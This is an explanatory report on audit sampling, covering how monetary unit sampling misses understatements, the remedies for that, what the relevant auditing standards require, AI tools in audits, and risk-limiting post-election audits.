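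The errors that auditors find mostly run in the same directions, as Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) found in the audits of 20 companies over five years. According to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, several other studies found the same pattern. One exception was Chan and Mo's 1998 study of local Chinese companies in Hong Kong, whose payables tended to be overstated. The companies' control systems did not allow for the local practice of paying for purchases in advance.

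The pattern for receivables may partly reflect how auditors look for errors. The same review cites five studies in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in receivables. Letters asking customers to confirm their balances uncovered more of the overstatements, presumably because customers have more reason to dispute a bill that is too high than one that is too low. Audit data therefore probably undercount understated receivables, and sampling by recorded amount adds to the undercount.

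Monetary unit sampling can show whether a company's recorded payables are genuine, but not how much the company has left out, which is what the auditor most needs to know. Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, also consider it a poor fit for liabilities, where the risk of missing items is great.

### Starting from another record

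The best remedy is to sample from a different record in which the missing amount should appear. Auditors call such a record a reciprocal population. To look for unrecorded debts to suppliers, for example, the auditor can sample the payments the company made after the year ended. If a January payment was for goods that arrived in December, the company owed the money at the end of December, and the debt should be in payables.

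An understated debt is more likely to be selected if the auditor samples later payments instead of recorded payables. Suppose the company owed a supplier $1,000 but recorded $10, then paid the full $1,000 in January. With a $5,000 sampling interval, the debt has a 0.2% chance of selection from payables, but the payment has a 20% chance of selection from the January payments. Of the $1,000 payment, $990 was missing from payables, so the taint is 0.99 and the projected understatement is $4,950, compared with $495,000 if the debt had been selected from payables. The usual upper limit works again because the taint is between 0 and 1, as it would be for an overstatement.

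The limit covers only debts the company has paid by the time of the test. GAO therefore adds invoices the company has received but not yet paid. The test will still miss a debt if the supplier has not sent a bill.

An auditor can find an unrecorded debt to a supplier by checking goods-received notes, which warehouse staff fill in when a delivery arrives, before the bill comes. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from the shipping log and check that the company billed the customer for each shipment. Starting from recorded sales and looking for the shipments would show whether those sales are real, but it would not find missing ones.

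Shipping records often list quantities without prices, so the auditor can't sample them by the dollar. GAO suggests drawing documents at random or at regular intervals and taking at least 25% more than MUS would require, so a sample of 100 becomes at least 125. If the company billed all 125 shipments, the upper limit on the share of unbilled shipments is 3.00 ÷ 125, or 2.4%. Applied to $500,000 of recorded sales, that gives an upper limit of $12,000 in unbilled sales.

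An estimate based on the upper error rate, which GAO describes as conservative, could be too low if the missing sales are large. If the unbilled shipments were ten times as valuable as the average shipment, 2.4% of shipments could be worth far more than $12,000. Looking up the prices of the largest shipments and checking all of those first would reduce this risk.

Supplier statements come from outside the company and list what suppliers believe they are owed. The auditor should choose suppliers by how much the company bought from them during the year, because choosing by recorded debt would make those with understated balances less likely to be selected. A supplier with a zero balance and $200,000 of sales to the company is an obvious one to ask. This method will still miss a supplier that appears nowhere in the company's records.

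### Sampling zero and small balances separately

If there is no suitable second record, the auditor can draw a separate sample from the zero and small balances, in which each balance is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 1,000 customers have recorded balances below $100, and 15 of them owe $1,000 but are recorded at $10. The ledger is then $14,850 too low. The original dollar sample has only a 3% chance of including any of the 15. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 customers has about a 54% chance, and a sample of 180 has a 95% chance.

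That is a lot of extra work for an auditor whose main sample is only 100 items. A clean sample of 180 rules out 15 or more wrong accounts at a 5% risk, but it doesn't limit how much each wrong account is really worth, so the auditor needs a maximum from another source. If the company never lets a customer owe more than $5,000, the 14 accounts that could still be wrong might together be understated by nearly $70,000, well above the tolerable misstatement of $15,000.

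Lakis and Masiulevičius report that Anderson and others suggested in 2015 adding a small constant to zero values so that they can enter the dollar sample. This amounts to an equal-probability sample of the zero balances. Adding $10 to each of 1,000 zero balances adds $10,000 to the total, which yields two selections at a $5,000 interval. To get the 50 selections in the previous example, the auditor would need to add $250 to each balance. The separate sample is easier to understand because the auditor chooses its size directly.

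Alternatively, the auditor can divide the whole ledger into groups by recorded amount, called strata, and use the classical difference method within each. If the auditor draws 50 of the 1,000 smallest balances, each sampled balance represents 20. A balance that is $990 too low then projects to −$19,800 instead of −$495,000. Zero balances can go in the same group, and the method gives both an upper and a lower limit.

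GAO recommends classical sampling when the auditor expects understatements larger than the amounts selected. The choice of method also depends on how common the auditor expects errors to be. GAO's own auditors use MUS when they expect up to 10% of items to be wrong and classical sampling when they expect more than 30%, and they decide case by case in between.

The classical approach suits an inventory with frequent errors in both directions. It is a poor choice for a receivables ledger with a few badly understated balances, because the difference method is unreliable when errors are rare. Grouping the balances makes a rare understatement easier to find, but a confidence interval based on one or two errors is still unreliable.

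### Checking the total instead of the items

An auditor can also use an analytical procedure, which means estimating what an account should contain and comparing the estimate with the books. Because the estimate doesn't start from the recorded items, the comparison can reveal amounts that are missing altogether.

In an example from GAO, a borrower has an average loan balance of $1 billion at an average interest rate of 8%, so the auditor expects $80 million of interest. The books show $95 million, and the auditor has decided to investigate any difference above $5 million. Managers say they borrowed more and rates went up. That explains the direction of the difference but not its size, so the auditor asks for figures. A higher average rate accounts for $10 million and extra borrowing for another $4.5 million, and letters and statements from the lenders support both. The auditor accepts the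 remaining $0.5 million.

If the books had shown $65 million, the same comparison would have suggested that some interest was missing. No sample of recorded interest payments could do that. But the method can't detect anything smaller than the chosen threshold, and an overstatement elsewhere in the account can offset an understatement. GAO also warns that the risk of a wrong conclusion may be higher than in a test of individual items, because so much depends on the auditor's judgment. The method suits interest and rent because the auditor can calculate them from a few known figures. The amount owed to hundreds of suppliers on a particular day is much harder to predict.

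### Whether understatements may offset overstatements

When a sample contains errors in both directions, the auditor has to decide whether to net them, meaning to subtract the understatements from the overstatements. The choice can decide whether an account passes. Take a sample with an interval of $4,000, a tolerable misstatement of $15,000, one taint of 0.60 and one of −0.60. Ignoring the understatement gives an upper limit of:

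$4,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.60) = $16,200

The account fails. The projected understatement is $4,000 × 0.60 = $2,400, and subtracting it lowers the limit to $13,800, so the account passes.

The case for netting is that the auditor is testing a total, and posting a payment to the wrong customer's account doesn't change the total. Suppose such a mistake makes one balance appear as $1,500 and another as $500, when both should be $1,000. At a $5,000 interval, the first balance has a 30% chance of selection and, if selected, projects to an overstatement of $1,667. The second has a 10% chance and projects to an understatement of $5,000. On average, the two projections cancel. An auditor who counted only the overstatements would project, on average, a $500 error that does not exist in the total.

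The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires auditors to accumulate their best estimate of the total misstatement in each account they test, including amounts projected from samples. This estimate has to include both overstatements and understatements. In an inventory where the two are about equally common, leaving out the understatements would make the estimate far too high.

Subtracting the projected understatement from the upper limit, however, treats the understatement as a known amount, although it may come from a single item that happened to enter the sample. The AICPA's example of six errors gave a limit of $35,253. If that sample had also included the customer recorded at $10, netting would have changed the limit to −$459,747. The auditor would then have had to conclude that the account was greatly understated, despite the evidence of overstatement from all the other items.

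Some software avoids this by leaving understatements out of the limit. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, part of the manual for an audit program, explains that the program enters projected understatements as 0.00 when it calculates the upper limit. This is cautious and safe, because an account's net overstatement can never be larger than its overstatements alone, but it increases the number of sound accounts that fail.

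Shekhar and colleagues count the size of every error and ignore its sign, so an overstatement of $100 and an understatement of $100 make $200 of misstatement. This is a good measure of how reliably a company records individual transactions, but not of whether their total is right.

The most defensible practice is to subtract understatements from overstatements in the best estimate but not in the upper limit. The auditor should also report the two kinds of error separately, because they may have different causes. For example, $40,000 of fictitious sales and $40,000 of forgotten invoices leave the total unchanged, but the fictitious sales may be fraud and should still be investigated. If the auditor wants understatements to reduce the limit, a separate sample designed to find them would be much better evidence than the few that turn up by chance.

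### Recording less to avoid a check

MUS discourages one kind of fraud and rewards another. A manager who invents receivables has to record them, and each false dollar adds to the chance of a check. Even splitting them into tiny balances leaves the auditor's planned 5% risk intact. A manager who hides debts is in the opposite position. Recording a $1,000 debt at $500 hides $500 and halves the chance of selection. Recording it at $10 hides $990 and cuts the chance from 20% to 0.2%, and leaving it out hides all of it with no risk from the sample. The bigger the lie, the safer it is. (A benefit office that wrongly refuses a claim, and so records a payment of zero, gets the same protection.)

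Assets can also be understated on purpose. A clerk might ship $1,000 of goods to a friend and bill only $10. The balance is unlikely to enter the sample, and if it does, the friend will confirm it. The auditor would have to compare the bill with the shipment and the price list to find the other $990.

The PCAOB requires that every item in a population have an opportunity to be selected. A $10 balance meets that requirement in a dollar sample, but its 1 in 500 chance of selection won't deter anyone. A separate random sample of small balances is a better deterrent because lowering the recorded amount further doesn't reduce the chance of selection.

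An even better basis for selection is a figure that the bookkeeper can't change, such as a payment on a bank statement or a supplier's own record of its sales. A shipping log is useful only if someone else keeps it, since a clerk who controls both the log and the ledger can leave a shipment out of both. Later payments are harder to hide, but a manager who knows when the auditor will stop looking can delay them until after that date. Asking suppliers directly what they are owed stops the delay from hiding the debt, provided the auditor chooses which suppliers to ask.

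## What auditing standards say, and how auditors use the method today

The two main standards on audit sampling allow monetary unit sampling but don't require it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), which the UK, Ireland and many other countries use in national editions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB's) AS 2315 covers audits of US public companies. Under both, the auditor can choose between statistical sampling and sampling by judgment, but has certain duties either way.

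### Where the method appears in the standards

*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the edition issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets out its binding requirements in less than two pages, and they do not mention monetary unit sampling. The method appears only in the explanatory material and appendices. Appendix 1 describes selection by monetary unit as an approach that "may be efficient" for tests of details, because it directs effort to the larger items and can lead to smaller samples. The PCAOB mentions the method only once, as probability-proportional-to-size sampling, in a footnote on random-based selection.

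Under ISA 530, sampling is statistical only if the auditor selects the sample at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including measuring the sampling risk. An auditor who selects items by monetary unit but evaluates the errors by judgment alone is therefore using non-statistical sampling. Sample size does not affect the classification.

The PCAOB says that statistical sampling helps the auditor design an efficient sample and measure how much evidence it provides, but costs more in training, design and selection. That comparison comes from a standard that first applied to accounts for periods ending on or after June 25, 1983. Software has since removed most of the cost of selecting items and computing limits, though auditors still have to learn what the results mean. A properly designed non-statistical sample, which relies on the auditor's judgment, should ordinarily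 be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

The two approaches differ most when the auditor evaluates the results. PCAOB gives the example of a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000 and a projected misstatement of $10,000. If the sample was of an appropriate size, the auditor may be reasonably assured that the account is acceptable. MUS shows how much depends on that condition. With 60 selections, the minimum at a 5% risk if the auditor expects no errors, a single partly false item that projects to $10,000 gives an upper limit of:

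3.00 × $16,667 + 1.75 × $10,000 = $67,500

The account fails. It would take 93 selections to bring the limit below $50,000 with the same projection.

The PCAOB's example for tests of controls follows the statistics more closely. If the auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of skipped approvals, a sample of 60 with none skipped is acceptable, and one with two or more probably is not. The sample size of 60 is the confidence factor of 3.00 divided by 0.05. The example doesn't cover exactly one skipped approval. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 19% chance of finding at most one in a sample of 60, so an auditor who wants to limit this risk to 5% should not accept that result.

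### Duties that apply to any sample

Under ISA 530, the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete. For MUS, the auditor can start by comparing the list with the control total, but needs a separate test to find unrecorded items.

ISA 530 also requires that each sampling unit have a chance of selection. The sampling unit can be a dollar, and a balance of zero contains no dollars, so a dollar sample could satisfy the rule even though it can never select a zero balance. The PCAOB's version refers to items instead, so an auditor following it has to treat zero balances as a separate population or test them in another way.

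AS 2315 also directs auditors to examine every item for which sampling risk is unacceptable, such as one that could be misstated by the whole tolerable amount. Fixed-interval selection automatically includes such items, because at a 5% risk the interval is at most a third of the tolerable misstatement.

Sometimes the auditor cannot test a selected item, for instance because the company has lost the paperwork. If no suitable alternative test is possible, IAASA requires the auditor to count the item as a misstatement. Otherwise, a company could remove an error from the sample by losing an invoice. In the $500,000 account with a $5,000 interval, counting one such item as completely false raises the limit from $15,000 to $23,750. If the selected item is a properly voided check, the auditor replaces it with another item because there is nothing to test.

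The PCAOB's rule is slightly more flexible. The auditor can leave the item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change the conclusion, but must still consider whether the missing paperwork suggests fraud or dishonest management. In practice, auditors need alternative checks. In the AICPA's example of bank loans, 81 of the 281 customers did not reply. Counting all 81 balances as false would have added at least $1.4 million to the account's projected misstatement, when the tolerable misstatement was $55,000.

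Both standards require the auditor to project the errors in a sample to the population. In AS 2315's example, the auditor selects every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement in the 50 items sampled, and multiplies by 20 to project $60,000. This method would give the wrong answer for a dollar sample, in which large items are overrepresented, so the auditor has to use taints instead.

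ISA 530 lets auditors leave a misstatement out of the projection only if it is an anomaly, meaning that it is demonstrably unrepresentative of the rest of the population. They must still count its actual amount. The standard limits this exception to "extremely rare circumstances" and requires auditors to do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the misstatement does not affect the remaining items. AS 2315 has no such exception.

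The AICPA's sample with six errors shows why the requirement is so strict. One error was a $50 balance that should have been zero. Calling it an anomaly would reduce the projected misstatement from $13,000 to $8,050 and the upper limit from $35,253 to about $27,570. A company has good reason to offer an explanation for an error, and almost any error looks unusual once the auditor knows how it happened.

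It is safer to use the explanation for an error to look for other items with the same cause. If several errors came from one branch, for example, the auditor can check everything from that branch. IAASA suggests this extended check when errors share a feature such as location or type of transaction, and notes that such errors may be deliberate.

Neither standard requires the auditor to compute an upper misstatement limit. Under ISA 530, the sample does not support a conclusion if the best estimate exceeds the tolerable misstatement, and an estimate just below it is a warning. The auditor would therefore have to use judgment to decide on the six-error sample, even though its upper limit is more than twice the tolerable misstatement.

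### How other evidence reduces the sample

AS 2315 includes a model for deciding how much risk the sample may carry:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk of missing a material misstatement. IR, the inherent risk, is how susceptible the account is to misstatement before considering controls. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or detect the misstatement. AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as analytical procedures, miss it. TD is the allowed risk that the test of details misses it.

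Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%, control risk at 50%, and the risk that other tests miss a material misstatement at 30%. The allowable risk for the sample is then 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30), or 33%. In the $500,000 account with a 3% tolerable misstatement, that lowers the confidence factor from 3.00 to 1.10 and the sample from 100 selections to 37.

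The model's weakness is that it relies on the auditor's judgment of the other risks. If the controls are useless, control risk is 100% and the overall risk in this example is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula, but its table indicates that a test of details may be unnecessary when the other risks multiply to less than 5%, as they do with a control risk of 10% and a 30% risk that other tests miss a misstatement.

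An auditor can test both the controls and the amounts with one sample, using the larger of the two required sample sizes and evaluating the two kinds of error separately. A dollar sample estimates the share of dollars that were unapproved, which will be much lower than the share of unapproved invoices if staff usually skip approvals on small invoices. AS 2315 allows auditors to measure control failures by either their rate or the amount of money involved, so the auditor should decide which measure matters before drawing the sample.

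### Guides for auditors and for EU spending

The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* provides details that the standards leave out, including confidence factors, sample-size tables and worked evaluations. It is guidance rather than a standard, so auditors working under AICPA standards have to consider it but can use another method that meets the requirements.

European Union audits use the method on a large scale. National and regional bodies spend much of the EU budget, and audit authorities in each member state check samples of the spending. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the 2007–2013 and 2014–2020 spending periods, describes two versions of MUS. The conservative version uses the Poisson confidence factors and the AICPA's allowance for expected errors. The standard version relies on the normal distribution and usually needs a smaller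 sample, but it is riskier when errors are rare, as Neter and Loebbecke's results showed.

The EU rules for 2014–2020 tied the sample size to the quality of each programme's controls. The tolerable error was at most 2% of spending, and the confidence level could be as low as 60% for a highly reliable system but had to be at least 90% for an unreliable one. Using Poisson factors and assuming no expected errors, those limits give 46 selections for the highly reliable system and 116 for the unreliable one. For 2021–2027, Regulation 2021/1060 allows audit authorities to use non-statistical sampling if there are fewer than 300 sampling units, as long as they randomly select at least 10% of them.

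The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget as a whole, also uses MUS to select payments. It estimated that 3.6% of spending from the 2024 budget was affected by error, down from 5.6% for 2023 but still above its 2% materiality threshold. An error is usually a payment that broke the funding rules, such as a grant for an ineligible cost, and need not involve fraud. MUS suits grants because the main worry is overpayment, and the error in a payment is rarely larger than the payment itself.

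### What large firms do

Because the standards leave so much to judgment, firms have developed different policies. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed sampling experts at six large firms, who described different sampling methods and different inputs for choosing the sample size. Two firms could therefore check quite different numbers of items in the same account. The experts also complained that teams sometimes fail to project small errors, which is more serious because both standards require projection.

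That survey dates from 2015, and audit firms have since invested heavily in software. A report from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, summarised in Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026), found that firms are increasingly building data analytics, AI and automation into their work. In November 2026, KPMG introduced what it calls an AI-native audit platform in the United States (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*). Such systems raise the question of whether auditors still need to sample.

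### Scanning every entry

Software can compare every sale in a ledger with its order, shipping record and payment, and flag those that do not match. It can also recalculate every total and find every duplicate invoice number. These checks carry no sampling risk because they cover every item.

But a dishonest manager can invoice a customer who does not exist and create an order and shipping record to match. The three documents will agree, so the software will accept the sale. To detect the fraud, the auditor needs evidence that the manager does not control. In its discussion of non-sampling risk, AS 2315 notes that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

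Electronic evidence from outside the company can greatly reduce the sample. Suppose software matches $450,000 of the $500,000 receivables account to customer payments made after year-end, and the auditor has confirmed those payments with the bank. That leaves $50,000 to test, so with the same $5,000 sampling interval, the auditor needs 10 selections instead of 100. If the software had matched the $450,000 only to the company's own shipping records, the auditor would have little reason to reduce the sample.

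Selecting only 10 items assumes that every match is correct. The PCAOB advises using a lower tolerable misstatement when sampling only part of an account, to leave room for errors in the rest. If the auditor reserves $3,000 of the $15,000 tolerable misstatement for wrong matches, the interval falls to $4,000 and the sample grows to 13, which still saves a lot of work.

The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), which explains the standards without changing them, addresses these tests. The software flags likely errors, called exceptions, and the auditor has to investigate whether they are really wrong. When there are many exceptions, the auditor may be able to check a sample of them, and MUS would work well for this. If the software flags 3,000 entries worth $200,000 in total, an interval of $5,000 gives 40 selections.

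The limit from those 40 would cover only the flagged entries. The auditor would still need evidence about the entries that passed, from another test or another part of the audit. The IAASB also says that auditors must still allow for undetected misstatements after testing a whole population, because the software may not have been designed to find every relevant kind of error.

It is reasonable to refine a test so that the software flags fewer entries if the auditor has misunderstood the business, or if a change of accounting system has made some months' data unsuitable. The IAASB rules out doing this to save work, to match last year's number of exceptions or to compensate for data that the auditor knows to be poor.

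Some regulators think the guidance is too lenient because it allows an auditor, where appropriate, to use other procedures on the original population instead of testing all the exceptions. According to the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025), they fear that auditors will ignore an inconveniently long list of exceptions and draw an ordinary sample instead, and they argue that auditors cannot "unsee" the exceptions.

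The regulators are right to object, because ignoring the flagged entries discards the best evidence available, even when a new sample is large enough to detect the problem. Suppose the software flags $20,000 of the $500,000 account, and all of it is false. A new sample of 100 dollars from the whole account has only a 1.7% chance of missing every false dollar, but the auditor already knows where to look.

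Inspectors have also found that auditors do not consistently check whether the data going into a tool is relevant and reliable, whether the tool works as designed, or whether its output serves the purpose of the test. If a file is missing entries, the report will still show that the software checked every entry it received, which can give a false sense of security.

### The proposed changes to international standards

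In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 (how auditors respond to risks), ISA 500 (audit evidence) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures). Comments are due by December 15, 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions, and the board proposes that they take effect about 18 months after approval. The changes are therefore unlikely to apply to accounting periods beginning before about the middle of 2029.

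One proposal could reduce how often auditors sample amounts, although ISA 530 is not among the three standards. At present, auditors must perform a substantive procedure, meaning a test aimed directly at finding misstatements, on every material account or class of transactions. The proposal would remove that requirement, as the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, explains in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Tests of controls alone would be enough if the account's inherent risk is not at the higher end, the auditor has not classed the risk as significant, and the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level.

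The argument for the change is that auditors now assess risks more rigorously, following a 2019 revision of another standard, so they can direct more work to the accounts that need it. The argument against it is that the present rule protects against mistakes in that assessment. If an auditor wrongly believes that an account is low-risk, testing the amounts may reveal the mistake, while testing controls may not, because false invoices can have every required approval. The IAASB proposes to compensate with stronger documentation and a final evaluation of whether the evidence is sufficient, but neither would test the amounts.

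The proposed ISA 500 deals more directly with the problems that inspectors found. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information rather than just consider them, including its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias where these matter. They would also need evidence that the information is reliable, from testing the controls over it or from other procedures. Both requirements would apply to a ledger that software scans as well as to the documents behind a sample of 50 invoices.

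Under the proposed ISA 520, an auditor who uses an analytical procedure as a substantive test would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. The threshold for investigating differences could not exceed performance materiality, the reduced materiality figure auditors use to plan their tests. For a significant risk, an auditor relying only on substantive procedures would have to include a test of details, as the current rules require.

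Auditors have found it hard to decide whether a software test counts as a test of details, an analytical procedure or something else. Another change leaves room for techniques that fit neither type. AUASB notes that the new definition of substantive procedures "includes" the two existing types instead of consisting only of them.

### Rules for AI tools

So far, regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of writing separate auditing standards for it. On November 11, 2026, the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools, which add no requirements. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the first guide covers what counts as an AI tool, the stages of its use, and the responsibilities of the firm and each audit team. The second, due in early 2027, will cover checks before a firm starts using a tool, and later ones will cover its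 use in audits and monitoring afterwards.

The UK's FRC has been more specific, issuing guidance on generative and agentic AI that ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes as the first from any audit regulator. Generative tools produce text or other content, and agentic ones can carry out several steps of a task on their own. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* lists the guidance's three kinds of risk. The tool may produce a flawed output, the auditor may misunderstand a correct one, or the firm's methodology may allow an approach that does not meet the standards. In a sampling test, for example, the tool might invent a delivery date, the auditor might take "no exceptions" to mean "no misstatements", or the firm might let a scan of internal records replace letters to customers.

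*FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FRC added guidance on staying independent of clients when using technology. The AICPA had issued a practice aid the month before. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid covers both companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it in their tests, and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgments.

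In the United States, the PCAOB has amended its evidence standards for audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. An auditor who uses software to select entries to investigate must consider whether those entries point to misstatements or weak controls. The board also asked for public comment in 2026, but CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that existing standards still largely govern AI tools. An amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on December 15, 2026, but changes only the paragraph on non-sampling risk and leaves the choice of sampling method open.

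That paragraph covers the risk that AI tools are most likely to change. If a tool can read contracts and delivery notes at low cost, the auditor can check a much larger sample, which reduces sampling risk. But the usual calculation assumes that whoever checks a false item will recognise it. If 3% of the dollars in an account are false, a sample of 100 has a 4.8% chance of revealing none of them when every false item is recognised, and a 6.5% chance when the tool recognises only 90% of false items. About 10 more selections bring the chance back to roughly 5%.

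Extra selections help only if the tool's mistakes are independent. If it accepts every invoice with a convincing forged signature, it will do so in a sample of 10,000 just as in a sample of 100. An auditor can look for this weakness by having a person recheck some of the items the tool passed against evidence from outside the company, and by testing the tool on forged documents.

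## Votes, views and benefit claims: sampling by consequence outside accounting

Monetary unit sampling works because the recorded amount limits how much of an item can be false. A batch of ballots, a video or a refused claim for unemployment benefit has no recorded amount of that kind, so sampling by consequence needs a different measure of size. Election officials can use the largest error a batch could contain, and online platforms use the number of views. Refused benefit claims are harder to deal with, and US agencies draw a separate sample of them.

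### Elections: the largest error a batch could hold

In most US elections, machines count paper ballots, and officials can check the machines by counting some of the paper by hand. They often count in batches, such as all the ballots cast in person at one precinct. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* that officials have to report the machine's subtotal for every batch before they choose which batches to count.

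People and machines read some untidy marks differently, so a hand count of any size will probably find a few errors. Errors matter only if they are large enough to make the wrong candidate win. The winner's margin therefore serves as the tolerable misstatement, though nobody chooses it.

An audit is risk-limiting if it has at least a stated chance of leading to a full hand count when the outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, that chance is at least 90%. Hall and colleagues advise against changing an outcome on the evidence of a sample alone, because that could turn a correct result into a wrong one. Officials should therefore count every ballot before they name a different winner, whereas a company can write down its receivables by the misstatement projected from a sample.

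The number of votes recorded for the winner might seem the natural size measure, since it resembles a recorded amount. But a machine can also help the winner by failing to record votes for the loser, and those votes would add nothing to a batch's chance of selection. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, instead recommended drawing batches in proportion to an upper limit on the error in each one, and pointed out the similarity to dollar-unit sampling. In a two-candidate contest, that limit is:

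Largest possible error = votes reported for the winner − votes reported for the loser + ballots in the batch

Suppose a batch of 400 ballots shows 220 votes for the winner and 180 for the loser, a lead of 40. In the worst case, all 400 were really for the loser. The winner should then have trailed by 400, so the batch would overstate the margin by 440 votes.

The next table applies the formula to five possible batches of 400 ballots from a made-up election with 116,000 ballots and a margin of 4,000 votes. The formula's results for all the batches add up to the number of ballots plus the margin, so the total possible error is 120,000 votes.

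| Reported for winner | Reported for loser | No valid vote | Largest possible error (votes) | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0.67% |
| 220 | 180 | 0 | 440 | 0.37% |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0.17% |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | none |

The third batch has no recorded votes, perhaps because the scanner failed. Sampling by recorded votes would never select it, just as a dollar sample never selects a zero balance. Sampling by possible error gives it nearly the same chance as an ordinary batch. It never selects the last batch, but that batch can't have helped the winner, because the machine recorded every vote in it for the loser.

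The taint of a batch is the amount by which it overstates the margin, divided by its largest possible error. If the machine switched 50 votes from the loser to the winner in the second batch, the margin is 100 votes too high and the taint is 100 ÷ 440, or 0.23. If it failed to read 50 votes for the loser in the third batch, the taint is 50 ÷ 400, or 0.125. An error that hurt the winner gives a negative taint. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, show that no taint can be above 1, and that the average taint per draw equals the total error divided by the total possible error. Both facts also hold for overstatements in a dollar sample, but in an election audit they cover unrecorded votes as well.

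The formula depends on an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, which should come from a source other than the machine being checked. Hall and colleagues mention a voting system in Humboldt County, California, that silently dropped 197 ballots from its database. An audit that took its list of batches from such a database could miss those ballots, as a financial auditor would miss an unrecorded invoice.

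### Cruder measures of possible error

Aslam and colleagues simplified the size measure in their main examples by assuming that a cheat would not risk switching more than 20% of the votes in a precinct. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the largest possible error under this assumption is 40% of the votes cast there. They tested this on a 2004 congressional race in Ohio with 640 precincts, the largest of which had 12 times as many votes as the smallest. For a margin of 1% and a 92% chance of detecting a wrong outcome, sampling in proportion to size required counting about 50,400 votes. An earlier method that gave every precinct the same chance of selection required about 95,200.

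The 20% assumption cuts the Ohio audit from 254 draws to 100 at the same confidence, because it lowers the total possible error from 101 times the margin to 40 times. Hall and colleagues found the assumption unconvincing, and the full formula is safer because it holds even if a machine gets an entire precinct wrong.

Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling*, raises a separate objection to sampling by votes cast, that it ignores how the votes were split. In a 2004 contest for the Utah legislature, the largest precinct had 996 ballots, with 599 for the winner and 340 for the runner-up, so its largest possible error was 1,255 votes. A precinct with 871 ballots could hold a larger error, 1,324 votes, because the winner had a bigger lead there. Sampling by votes cast would have checked the 996-ballot precinct more often, even though its possible error was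 smaller.

### The Kaplan–Markov test

After counting the selected batches, officials need a rule for deciding whether to stop. One is the Kaplan–Markov test, which Harold Kaplan devised and Stark (2009) applied to samples of this kind in *Auditing a collection of races simultaneously*. The test uses the taints directly and does not need a table of confidence factors.

In the made-up election, the reported winner can have lost only if the errors add up to at least 4,000 of the possible 120,000 votes. The average taint per draw would then be at least 1/30. Officials start with a figure, *P*, equal to 1, and after each draw they multiply it by:

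(1 − 1/30) ÷ (1 − taint)

They can stop as soon as *P* falls below the risk limit. A clean batch has a taint of zero and multiplies *P* by 29/30. After 68 clean draws, *P* is (29/30)^68, or 0.0997, just below 10%.

This is the betting method for financial audits, played at the maximum stake, and the gambler's money is 1/*P*. If the reported outcome is wrong, 1 − taint averages at most 29/30, so the bets are at best fair to the gambler. Officials can therefore check the result after every batch without raising the risk of confirming a wrong outcome.

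The number of draws rises if one of the batches is wrong. This table assumes that officials find a single error before they stop and that all the other batches are correct.

| Taint of the wrong batch | Draws needed for a 10% risk limit |
|---|---|
| −0.04 | 67 |
| No error | 68 |
| 0.04 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 77 |
| 0.50 | 89 |
| 0.90 | 136 |
| 1.00 | Full hand count |

Small errors add few draws, which suits elections, where officials expect a few misread ballots. A taint of 1 makes the divisor zero and forces a full hand count, just as one completely false item wipes out a maximum bet. Errors that hurt the winner, which are negative taints, slightly reduce the number of draws, and the test remains valid however large they are. Subtracting understatements from the Stringer bound has no such justification.

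The workload depends mainly on the margin. Since the total possible error is the number of ballots plus the margin, its ratio to the margin is:

1 + ballots ÷ margin

A ratio of 30 corresponds to a margin of about 3.4% of the ballots. If the margin were 0.5%, the ratio would be 201 and the audit would take 462 draws. With 290 batches of similar size, those draws would cover about 80% of the ballots, so officials might as well count them all.

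Counting whole batches takes a lot of work even when the margin is comfortable. The 68 draws in the made-up election would select about 61 different batches, containing roughly 24,000 ballots. The formula does not include batch size, so if each ballot were its own batch, officials would look at no more than 68 ballots. That requires a voting system that stores its reading of each ballot in a form officials can match to the paper. Ottoboni and colleagues give an example with 110,000 ballots and a margin of 1.8%, where officials would compare 263 individual ballots with their machine readings if there are no errors. Ballot polling, in which officials draw individual ballots but have no machine readings to compare them with, would take about 14,000 ballots.

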